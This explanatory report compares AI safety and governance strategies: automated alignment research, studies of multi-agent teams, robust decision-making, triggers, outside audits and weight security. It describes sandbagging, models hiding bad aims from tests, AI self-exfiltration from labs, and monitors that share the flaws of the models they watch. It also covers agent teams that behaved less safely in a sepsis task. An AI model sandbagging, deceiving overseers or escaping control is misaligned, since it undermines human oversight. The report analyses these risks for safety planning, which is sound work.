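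Using AI for alignment research works only if AI becomes useful for that research well before it can undermine it unnoticed. If those two points are two years apart at the old pace of progress, people have one year at double the pace and about ten weeks at ten times the pace. The time starts to shrink just when it becomes valuable, because an AI that can do alignment research can usually speed up other AI research too.

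AI will probably also speed up the two kinds of research unequally. A laboratory can check a new training method by seeing whether the model scores higher. It is much harder to check whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested, especially one where it could seize power. The gap Kapoor and colleagues describe between easily checked and open-ended tasks is therefore a particular problem for this bet.

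An untrustworthy AI could also quietly do less than its best across much of its safety research, which Anthropic calls "diffuse sandbagging" and treats as a separate danger. This is harder to detect than a hidden backdoor, which leaves evidence in the code. If an AI suggests mediocre experiments, the results look the same as those of an honest researcher working on a hard problem.

Supporters can answer that they don't need to trust the AI completely. Checking an idea is often easier than having it, and different models can review one another's work. Researchers can also test an AI on alignment problems they have already solved and compare its results with its work on equally hard problems outside alignment. These checks work well against a model that is careless or only slightly more capable than its reviewers. They fail if the model recognizes the problems as tests, or if people can no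 longer follow the arguments they are checking.

Conditions in late 2026 are fairly favorable for this bet. AI completes a growing part of the work at Anthropic, but people still choose the important problems and judge the answers. A company could put much of its AI labor into alignment now. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic is doing this, because it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

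### One safe system among many agents

If one AI system will dominate all the others, its aims matter more than anything else, so it makes sense for the leading developer to put its best researchers and most of its spare time into getting that system right. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, defends a version of this strategy that doesn't require a single winner. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that a company at the frontier can show how to build AI responsibly and so raise standards across the industry.

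Relying on one careful company works only to the extent that its rivals copy it. In 2026 the lead changed hands within weeks, and open-weight models followed a few months behind, so nobody could know which system would matter most. Even if every developer made its own model safe, groups of those models could still cause harm that none would cause alone.

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks and found that teams of agents were better at reaching business goals than single agents but behaved less safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the reason. In one of its tasks, a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the agents in a team ran on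 the same Claude model.

The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how many missed cases to accept to save money.

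With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. When the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

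Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice harm, or try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage, though they explained the news results much less clearly. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead and having the coordinating agent write a safety specification for everyone helped most reliably.

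In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, each agent worked for a different person, and the agents had to share something limited, such as a clinic's calendar. Across 77 scenarios in four environments, these teams generally did worse than a single agent serving everyone. When agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the single agent. A larger share of agents were also idle in larger teams. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen.

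These failures are often fixable, but no single remedy worked everywhere, so someone has to find the right fix for each setting. A team lead helped with the computing budget but hardly at all with group orders and bookings, where agents often committed to an order before reading their messages. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read them rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for simply rerunning them. In the clinic, better instructions raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

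Copies of one model can also go wrong by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents choosing between two options, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. When the agents all saw the same record of success, they all chose the larger option in each of 24 trials and finished six jobs instead of the possible eight. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led AI agents to avoid the emptier road. Overall costs were lower in groups that mixed people and agents.

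These studies only partly support the worry about many agents, because the teams in the two main studies did not mix models from rival developers and included no hostile agents. Agents in mixed groups might be less likely to fail in the same ways, or they might misunderstand each other more. The larger obstacle is that nobody has the authority to appoint a safety lead for the agents of competing companies or states, as a company can for its own agents.

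One agent serving everybody often did best in these experiments, which could be an argument for concentrating on a single system. If a safe AI could take that role for the whole world, it might prevent the failures of the rest. But it would need authority over everyone else's agents, which brings back the danger of concentrated power. Until a system has that authority, making it safe does not solve the coordination problem.

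### What can wait for superintelligence

An aligned superintelligence could help with far more than coordination among agents, so in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave until it exists. Waiting makes sense if good superhuman advice will arrive before the problem becomes urgent and no opportunity disappears in the meantime. This is true of many scientific questions. If an aligned superintelligence can cure a disease five years from now, researchers don't need to prepare the political conditions for the cure first.

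Other problems come before any AI is wise and trustworthy enough to help prevent them. Before then, AI could help a small group seize power or help someone design a new weapon. Alignment is also one of these problems, because nobody can safely leave it to a system that isn't yet aligned.

Another group of problems arises late but is easiest to influence early. For example, countries may agree to share power or resources from space while none of them knows who will be ahead, but once one has a clear lead, it has less reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people can influence the order of events, for instance by speeding up the development of AI that improves forecasting and collective decisions.

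Leaving political problems to a superintelligence is riskier than it looks when AI research is fast and adoption is slow. A laboratory could have an AI that gives excellent advice months before any government ministry is allowed to use one or knows whether to trust it. During those months, the strategy would put political problems in the hands of the company that controls the system.

### How the bets fit together

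Automated research and learning from failures complement each other best. Known failures let researchers test whether an AI is fit to do alignment work, and AI can shorten each round of correction. Theory can help both by defining a good result more precisely. AI can in turn find proofs that theorists don't have time to find themselves.

Making one leading system safe is harder to combine with the other strategies. A developer that must stay ahead has a reason to shorten its tests, which leaves fewer rounds of correction. If it succeeds, though, its lead could give the other work more time. This strategy is most useful when the leading developer has time to spare, which it did not in 2026.

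Combining bets also gives less protection if they fail for the same reason. Suppose that learning from failures, automated research and making one system safe each have a 50% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together only 12.5% of the time. But if there were a 30% chance that models could hide bad aims from every available test, the chance of all three failing would be at least 30%, because developers would then miss the failures, trust automated researchers they shouldn't and approve an unsafe leading system. Theory depends least on catching a deceptive model in a test, which is a reason to continue some theoretical work even though it is the bet least likely to be ready in time.

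## Testing a strategy across hybrid outcomes

Every governance strategy in the earlier comparison runs into serious trouble in at least one test case, and nobody knows which cases will occur. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to results. Water planners often face the same problem, and some use a method that doesn't require choosing a forecast first.

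### Robust decision-making, step by step

The method is called robust decision-making, and RAND developed it around the turn of the millennium. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, as distinct from better predictions. An ordinary analysis starts with the best available prediction and looks for the plan that suits it. If people disagree about the prediction, they argue about that instead of about solutions. If they agree and turn out to be wrong, the plan may fail. Robust decision-making starts with the plans instead:

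1. List the strategies. The people involved also agree on their goals, on what is uncertain, and on a model that connects actions to results.
2. Generate many futures. Analysts vary the uncertain assumptions to get hundreds or thousands of different cases.
3. Score each strategy in each future.
4. Find where a strategy fails. A statistical search picks out the few conditions that best separate its failures from its successes.
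5. Revise the strategy and test it again, until the remaining weaknesses are acceptable.

In 2007 RAND used this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and its plan did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. Of six uncertain assumptions, three explained the failures: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rainwater reaching underground aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. The plan failed only when all three occurred together, so an analyst who changed one assumption at a time could have missed the problem.

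The agency then considered keeping the same first steps but checking every five years whether demand was outgrowing supply, and acting once the gap passed a set size. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this adaptive plan along with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Nobody had estimated how likely each future was, so failing in 120 of the 200 futures does not mean a 60% chance of failure.

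Hybrid AI outcomes are combinations of conditions, and there are far too many to examine by hand. In an essay on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis describes how Hua and Belfield assessed EU competition law against five uncertain features of AI development. These features can combine in 486 ways, so Hua and Belfield mostly judged the law against each one separately, which can hide problems that appear only in combination. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features, with 15,116,544 possible combinations, and used experts' forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios. Four scenarios are manageable, but they are only as reliable as the forecasts, and people use scenarios mainly because they doubt forecasts.

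People who test AI strategies mostly have to score a small number of outcomes by judgment. With a good model, a computer could score millions of combinations. Water planners can check much of their model against past rainfall and river flows, but there is no comparable model for predicting how an AI treaty or a national project would turn out.

### Expected value, worst case and maximum regret

Once each strategy has a score in each outcome, someone still has to choose. Write u(s, f) for the score of strategy s in outcome f, and p(f) for the probability of that outcome. Three common rules are:

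- Expected value: add up p(f) · u(s, f) over all outcomes, and choose the strategy with the highest total.
- Worst case: find each strategy's lowest score, and choose the strategy whose lowest score is highest.
- Maximum regret: in each outcome, subtract u(s, f) from the best score that any available strategy achieves there. The difference is the strategy's regret. Choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

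An invented example shows why hybrid outcomes need their own test. If takeoff is fast, Plan P relies on a gatekeeper, a single leading actor that keeps its models secure and refuses dangerous uses. If there are many actors, P relies on institutions having time to adapt. Plan Q spends part of its budget on safeguards that need neither a gatekeeper nor much time, so it does slightly worse than P in both standard scenarios. Both plans are scored from 0 to 100.

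| Outcome | P's score | Q's score | P's regret | Q's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, one actor | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Slow takeoff, many actors | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Fast takeoff, many actors | 10 | 45 | 35 | 0 |

Strategy P wins by all three rules if the list contains only the two pure scenarios. But P succeeds in each for a different reason, and neither reason holds in a fast takeoff with many actors. When that hybrid scenario is included, Q has the better worst case (45, versus 10 for P) and the smaller maximum regret (10 versus 35).

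If m is the probability of the mixture, P's expected value is 60 − 50m and Q's is 50 − 5m, so Q's is higher when m exceeds 10/45, or about 22%. The opposite mixture, a slow takeoff with one dominant actor, would be much less of a problem for P because it would provide both a gatekeeper and time. A planner who tested only that mixture would wrongly conclude that P holds up in hybrid outcomes.

The rules can also lead to three different choices. Suppose the fast takeoff with many actors has a probability of 10%, and a very cautious Plan R scores 46 in every outcome. P has the highest expected value (55, against 49.5 for Q and 46 for R). R has the best worst case, one point above Q's. Q has the smallest maximum regret, at 10, compared with 14 for R and 36 for P.

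Expected value is the natural choice for people who trust their probabilities. Worst-case reasoning makes sense if one outcome is so terrible that gains elsewhere can't make up for it, but here it gives up four points in each pure scenario to gain one in the mixture. Maximum regret avoids both extremes, but it depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose a reckless Plan S, which scores 100 in a fast takeoff with one actor and 0 otherwise, replaces R. Q's maximum regret rises to 50 and P's only to 40, so including S makes P beat Q, even though S loses to both.

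Practitioners of robust decision-making often look for a strategy that is good enough in as many outcomes as possible, a rule called robust satisficing. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask what justifies settling for good enough, and they find some support in voting theory. Each outcome can be treated as a voter who approves of every acceptable plan, and the plan with the most approvals wins. The winner depends on the threshold for good enough. Q wins at a threshold of 40, where it passes in all three outcomes and P passes in two, but P wins at 55, where it still passes in two and Q passes in none. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the literature on how small a regret has to be to count as small.

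### Five scenarios and twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has tried a simpler test on real policies. CFG's *AI Preparedness* looks for measures that would strengthen Europe in all of five scenarios:

- Plateau: AI progress slows, and open-weight models spread.
- Big AI: a few companies dominate.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete for strategic advantage, and safety comes second.
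- Diplomacy: a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate limits.
- Takeoff: AI fully automates its own research.

To build the scenarios, CFG started with 25 uncertain factors and kept nine, each as a yes-or-no question. Two were whether a single developer is at least a year ahead and whether AI can make the whole research process at least three times faster. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. CFG's staff removed the combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. The staff decided not to assign probabilities.

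Some of the combinations CFG removed matter for hybrid outcomes. It left out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought AI would not become a national security priority without that automation. In late 2026 the US government already describes AI as a race it intends to win, while the best estimate of research acceleration at Anthropic is about 2x, below CFG's threshold of 3x. CFG's definition of an arms race also requires huge government projects on both sides, so the excluded case has not fully occurred, but it no longer looks implausible. CFG also left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, because it found misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered the combination unlikely.

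CFG also treated the number of people using AI as a result of other factors, such as capability and competition, and did not vary it separately. That makes it harder to test a policy against a scenario in which fast research raises capability but adoption is slow.

Seven staff members then assessed over forty policy options. They scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, judged how it would perform in each scenario, and stated their overall confidence in it. They also voted for their ten favorites. CFG kept twenty options. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven saw serious risks in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future occurred.

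The assessments are useful for identifying policies that help in only one future, but less useful for mixtures of futures. For instance, CFG considers a partnership with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea essential in Arms Race but only moderately valuable in Takeoff, because progress would outpace diplomacy. If a rivalry took place at Takeoff speed, Europe would most need its partners when diplomacy was too slow to help much. The separate ratings don't show whether the need for partners or the slowness of diplomacy would matter more.

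CFG acknowledges that the scores are subjective, that its list leaves out policies that suit only one scenario or face prohibitive political barriers, and that the method doesn't capture how the options depend on one another. The last gap is serious, because CFG also warns governments against picking items from the list, saying that a missing part could undermine the rest. If so, the package needs to be tested as a whole, and a government that can carry out only half of it can't assume it will get half the benefit.

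### RAND's robust and timeline-contingent policies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted under researchers' direction, divides policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a completely different kind of AI. These include giving governments technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only under particular assumptions. For example, strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't.

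The review considers the common argument that governments should act as if AI will arrive soon because they would regret preparing too late more than preparing too early. A government that prepares early can still use its experts and testing facilities if AI comes late, but the harm could be severe if AI comes before a government is ready. According to the review, however, early action can also do lasting damage. Badly designed rules could favor large companies over new ones, obstruct open models and prevent research whose absence nobody would notice. The argument could also justify almost any amount of spending if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. RAND therefore recommends starting with policies that are useful whether AI comes early or late.

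Sorting policies by date covers only one dimension of a hybrid outcome. An international forum may be useful in both 2030 and 2050, but it may achieve little in either year if one company has already pulled far ahead. RAND also concedes that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time. A policy that looks robust can therefore fail because it takes too long to carry out.

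### Triggers

The water agency's plan became much more robust once it included a trigger, an observable event chosen in advance that would prompt a change of plan. The agency's trigger was a gap between supply and demand larger than a set size. For AI, RAND suggests that planners who expect a late arrival should revise their assumptions once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own.

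But RAND also warns against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, yet no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. RAND's advice is consistent if officials must reconsider their plan when AI reaches a trigger but remain free to decide what to do.

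This leaves officials free to do nothing, and even a short review can take too long when research is fast. It therefore seems sensible to make cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as more frequent testing, and to deliberate only about expensive or dangerous ones.

A trigger is useless if it comes too late for the response. Suppose officials need three months to notice that AI has crossed a threshold and another twelve to put a safeguard in place. If AI keeps progressing at its old pace, the threshold has to be at least 15 months of progress before the danger. If progress is twice as fast, the threshold has to be 30 months ahead, measured at the old pace, and if it is ten times as fast, 150 months, or more than twelve years. Hardly anyone could recognize a danger that far ahead. When progress is that fast, the slow work has to be finished before the trigger, which should only start a step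 that takes days or weeks. RAND similarly argues that a government can wait for evidence of job losses before it raises unemployment benefits, but needs years beforehand to pass the laws and set aside the money.

Measurements are also uncertain, so any threshold will produce some false alarms and miss some real dangers. If a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs M, acting has the lower expected cost once the probability of danger exceeds:

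F / (F + M)

If missing the danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, officials should act once the probability of danger reaches 10%. Waiting until they are fairly sure makes sense only if a false alarm would be worse than a missed danger.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that, besides wasting effort, false alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would state the threshold, the action and the resources set aside for it. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. Governments could use the registry to find out before a crisis whether two plans conflict, or whether everyone is counting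 on someone else to respond.

Companies have reasons to resist making precise commitments. A commitment limits their freedom, which may be valuable in negotiations, and the company bears the burden of slowing down while everyone shares the benefit. In experiments on climate cooperation that Mengesha cites, people stopped contributing enough when they didn't know exactly where the catastrophic threshold was, even though they wanted to cooperate. Nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds in AI are either, so a registry would probably help most with actions that are useful even if others do nothing.

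### Invented scores and selected scenarios

An obvious objection is that P's and Q's scores are invented and CFG's rest on the judgment of seven colleagues. Simulating thousands of futures on a computer wouldn't help if the equations were guesses too.

An analyst can check how wrong a score would have to be to change the decision. A result that would change if Q scored 43 in the mixture instead of 45 would not be worth acting on. If Q's score in the mixture is x, Q still has the smaller maximum regret as long as x is above 20, so the choice by regret stays the same even if the score of 45 is almost 25 points too high. Q has the higher expected value when the probability of the mixture exceeds 10/x, which is 22% if x is 45 and 50% if x is 20.

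The choice of scenarios can matter even more, since adding a single outcome made Q better than P. A real dispute over terrorism insurance in the United States depended on a similar choice. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. According to Lempert and colleagues, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a wide range of cases, and Congress renewed it.

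Whoever picks the scenarios can influence the answer, deliberately or not. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) uses case studies from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands to examine when different rules for measuring robustness agree. *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2021) recommends repeating an analysis with different rules and different sets of scenarios. The choice is easy if the same option keeps ranking first; otherwise, people have to use their judgment or accept that no option is clearly the most robust. For AI, it would also help if analysts published every combination they removed, as CFG partly did, and let opponents of a strategy add outcomes in which they expect it to fail.

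### Probabilities that don't go away

Critics also object that a strategy can look robust because it does well in many extremely unlikely futures. Refusing to estimate probabilities doesn't solve this, because counting futures in effect gives each one equal weight. For example, P is better in two of the three outcomes. If an analyst splits the fast takeoff with many actors into four variants, P is better in only two of six, although nothing about the world has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously because robustness is supposed to help precisely when probabilities are unavailable, but they think the objection may be answerable.

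Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but Convergence Analysis accepts that most will work in only some, so choosing one will usually require judging which scenarios are more likely. Scenario analysis can still show which probability matters. In the P and Q example, people only need to agree on whether the probability of the mixture is above or below 22%. If one adviser says 30% and another says 60%, both should choose Q. If one says 10% and the other says 30%, their estimates favor different strategies, P and Q, so they need to resolve that disagreement.

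It is also unclear whether robust decision-making leads to better results over the long run, because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, it is too new for anyone to have observed the long-term effects of decisions made with it. There is evidence that traditional planning does badly under deep uncertainty, but this doesn't show that robust decision-making is better than other alternatives. The water agency's failures fell from 120 to 30 only in a computer model. The case for using the method on AI therefore rests mainly on its logic, especially its ability to expose combinations that a planner would otherwise overlook.

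### Bland measures and bold bets

A search for policies that work in every outcome can end with policies that nobody objects to because they change very little. Hiring experts and tracking trends help in almost any future, but neither stops a dangerous model by itself. CFG's preference for politically feasible options also favors modest policies, but its list includes ambitious proposals, such as a jointly governed European laboratory with its own frontier-scale computing power, and a single capital market, which it rates as politically difficult.

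Defenders reply that expertise makes stronger action possible later. This is convincing only if someone can name the decision the experts would change and explain how changing it would prevent a particular failure. The water agency could do this, because regular monitoring led to corrective action that removed about 90 failures. An AI policy should meet the same test. A new monitoring office doesn't make a strategy more robust if the strategy still fails in the same outcomes as before.

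The objection is more serious if no moderate policy works in the outcome that matters most. In Convergence Analysis's comparison of governance strategies, only a moratorium helps when alignment is nearly impossible and time is short. Suppose a moderate plan scores 50 if alignment is manageable and 0 if it is nearly impossible, while a halt scores 20 and 40. Anyone who considers only the futures where alignment is manageable will reject the halt. But the halt has the higher expected value if the chance that alignment is nearly impossible exceeds 43%, and its maximum regret is smaller whatever that chance is, at 30 against 40. A careful comparison of strategies can therefore support a bold bet, though requiring a policy to do well in every scenario would rule it out.

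Different groups can also pursue different strategies. A government can prepare the inspections that a halt would need while companies improve their safeguards and researchers work on theory, and money can move between these efforts when a trigger is met. This works as long as the strategies don't interfere with each other. Preparing for a halt preserves most other options, but an open race for dominance would make a later halt much harder.

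## Measures that could hold up in most hybrids

Some measures fit several of these strategies, so governments and companies can start on them before they know which strategy they will need. Six candidates are defenses against cyber and biological attack, outside access to laboratories, security for weights and training methods, thresholds that trigger action, technology for verifying agreements, and rules that pace AI development. The table ranks them from least to most dependent on one scenario.

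| Rank | Measure | What it needs | Weakest test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defenses that work whoever holds the AI | People install them in time | Fast research, slow adoption |
| 2 | Outside access to laboratories | Leading developers cooperate, or a law makes them | Closed leaders, open followers |
| 3 | Security for weights and methods | Followers can't get the same abilities legally | Closed leaders, open followers |
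| 4 | Thresholds that trigger action | Someone measures the change early and has a response ready | Fast research, slow adoption |
| 5 | Technology to verify agreements | Rival governments want an agreement, and chips remain easy to count | Closed leaders, open followers |
| 6 | Pacing rules | Nearly everyone near the frontier slows down, or the leader has time to spare | Closed leaders, open followers |

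This order reflects how little each measure depends on other conditions, not how important it is. Defenses come first because fixing a software flaw stops attackers from using it, whether one company or twenty have AI that could exploit it, and requires no agreement. Access and security measures need only a few companies to act, while thresholds also need good measurements. Verification and pacing come last because they depend on what rivals do. But if AI research accelerates out of control inside one laboratory, a pacing rule addresses the problem much more directly than a software patch does.

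### Defenses against cyber and biological attack

According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Someone still has to write a repair for each flaw, and users have to install it. If maintainers could repair 500 flaws a week, they would need 66 weeks to finish. Until then, anyone who stole the list would have thousands of flaws to exploit.

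This measure is most useful when open-weight models follow closed ones, because it doesn't depend on stopping the spread of AI. It is weakest when adoption is slow. CFG rates AI-powered cyber defense for critical infrastructure as very urgent because security teams working at human speed can't keep up with automated attacks. But if every power company buys the same AI defender, one flaw exposes them all, as in the third test case. Better defenses also don't stop a company from gaining power by legal means.

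In October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe how the company compared the system with the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. Better filters make Claude safer to sell, but they don't apply to open-weight models that people download from other companies. CFG therefore recommends funding research on making open models harder to misuse. That would help more widely than improving one company's filters, although users can still retrain a model they have downloaded.

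Screening DNA orders is fairly cheap because it involves few suppliers. Vaccine factories and stockpiles cost far more, and governments have to pay for them years before knowing whether they will be needed. GovAI also recommends emergency plans for major cyber and biological incidents. These plans cost little and are useful in all four test cases.

### Outside access to laboratories

An outside evaluator can see things that a company leaves out of its public statements. How useful this is depends on what the evaluator may look at and publish. METR worked for Anthropic under three quite different arrangements in 2026. In the lightest, METR reviewed the company's claims about misalignment using only the internal risk report. In another, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also relied mainly on information the company supplied, but could run a few tests of its own.

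| METR's task | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit |
| Review the company's claims about misalignment | The internal risk report | Veto or redact |
| Measure research acceleration | Eleven weeks of work with extensive internal data, including the private risk report | Redact non-public information |

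In the last case, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This protection is useful because readers can at least learn that evidence is missing.

The deeper access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, the company added in the private version that it "seems plausible" AI was speeding up research by more than a factor of 2 overall, though it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public figure of less than 2. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger measures at a factor of 2.

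Outsiders also miss much of what models do. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known real-world harm, but a few unusual cases among so many could be an important warning.

In September, Dario Amodei proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with some. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring them at every frontier company. The law would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and testing by government agencies or licensed organizations. It would let the government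 block internal use as well as public release.

Lifland supports all of this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), but expects disputes over what to block because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably. The proposed federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), because liability alone gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

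Access in the United States currently depends on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. An auditor who depends on a company's fees may also hesitate to publish a damaging finding, a problem METR avoids by working unpaid. Auditors who see only documents would help little in the first test case, where the danger comes from unreleased models and how a company uses them.

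The European Union has delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which will now apply from December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). If AI can replace human researchers during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, most of these duties will begin afterward. They mainly concern AI in products and in areas such as hiring, education and infrastructure, so they would not have opened laboratories' internal research to inspection even on the original dates. The delay mostly weakens adaptation, because it gives firms less reason to prepare their systems early.

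Giving outside evaluators access helps whether one company is ahead or several are close together, and it could reveal a company that is gradually winning without alarming the public. It fails when the dangerous model comes from a laboratory in a country that won't admit evaluators. It can backfire if evaluators leak research secrets, or if a shallow review gives people unwarranted confidence in a model. It requires little staff time. METR's work on acceleration took about two and a half people eleven weeks. GovAI also proposes regular reports to governments on how far a company has automated its research, how fast its AI is progressing, how it divides its research spending and whether AI takes part in major research decisions. These reports would take even less staff time, but someone would have to check them.

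### Security for weights and training methods

A stolen model gives a rival the leader's abilities without the leader's safeguards. A laboratory can slow a thief by capping how fast data can leave its network. At 10 megabits per second, copying weights as large as Kimi K3's would take about two weeks, compared with three and a half hours at a gigabit per second. The cap doesn't protect a training recipe, which could fit into an email or an employee's memory. GovAI therefore recommends that AI research take place in isolated environments, such as networks with no connection to the internet.

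Isolation also makes it harder for an AI to copy itself out of a laboratory, so it helps in a fast takeoff even if no foreign spies target the laboratory. Anthropic's safety policy includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and other AI systems. A plan like this needs independent reviewers, because an AI that watches copies of itself may share their flaws.

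Security protects a lead against theft, but not against followers that train on a public model's answers or find the same ideas themselves. Good security can also make the second test case worse, because a company that protects its secrets well and keeps its best models unreleased can pull ahead without anyone noticing. This is a reason to combine security with outside access.

Besides preventing theft, governments can restrict who may use a closed model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a 2026 Commerce Department order that told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. An order like that would slow foreign followers that learn from the model's answers. It would also take the model away from hospitals and network defenders abroad,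 which would give foreign companies another reason to choose open weights.

Isolated networks make research slower and less convenient, and secure buildings take years to construct, which is why CFG recommends that Europe start on a high-security data center now. A company that waits until theft becomes likely will probably have to choose between stopping its research and continuing with weak protection.

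### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a detailed example of a trigger. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and its current version dates from July 2026. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, the company can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which has to meet three conditions:

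- Progress in one year equals two years of progress at baseline. The baseline takes account of what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and of the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

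On November 6, 2026, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The condition about AI's share is fairly easy to meet, since the policy requires only a substantial part. The conclusion is weaker on the baseline, because METR compared recent progress with a slow period at Anthropic. A comparison with the fastest earlier progress could give a factor below 2.

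METR had been more cautious in its review of the risk report's section on automated research, calling it only plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. So some outsiders also doubt that the threshold was crossed.

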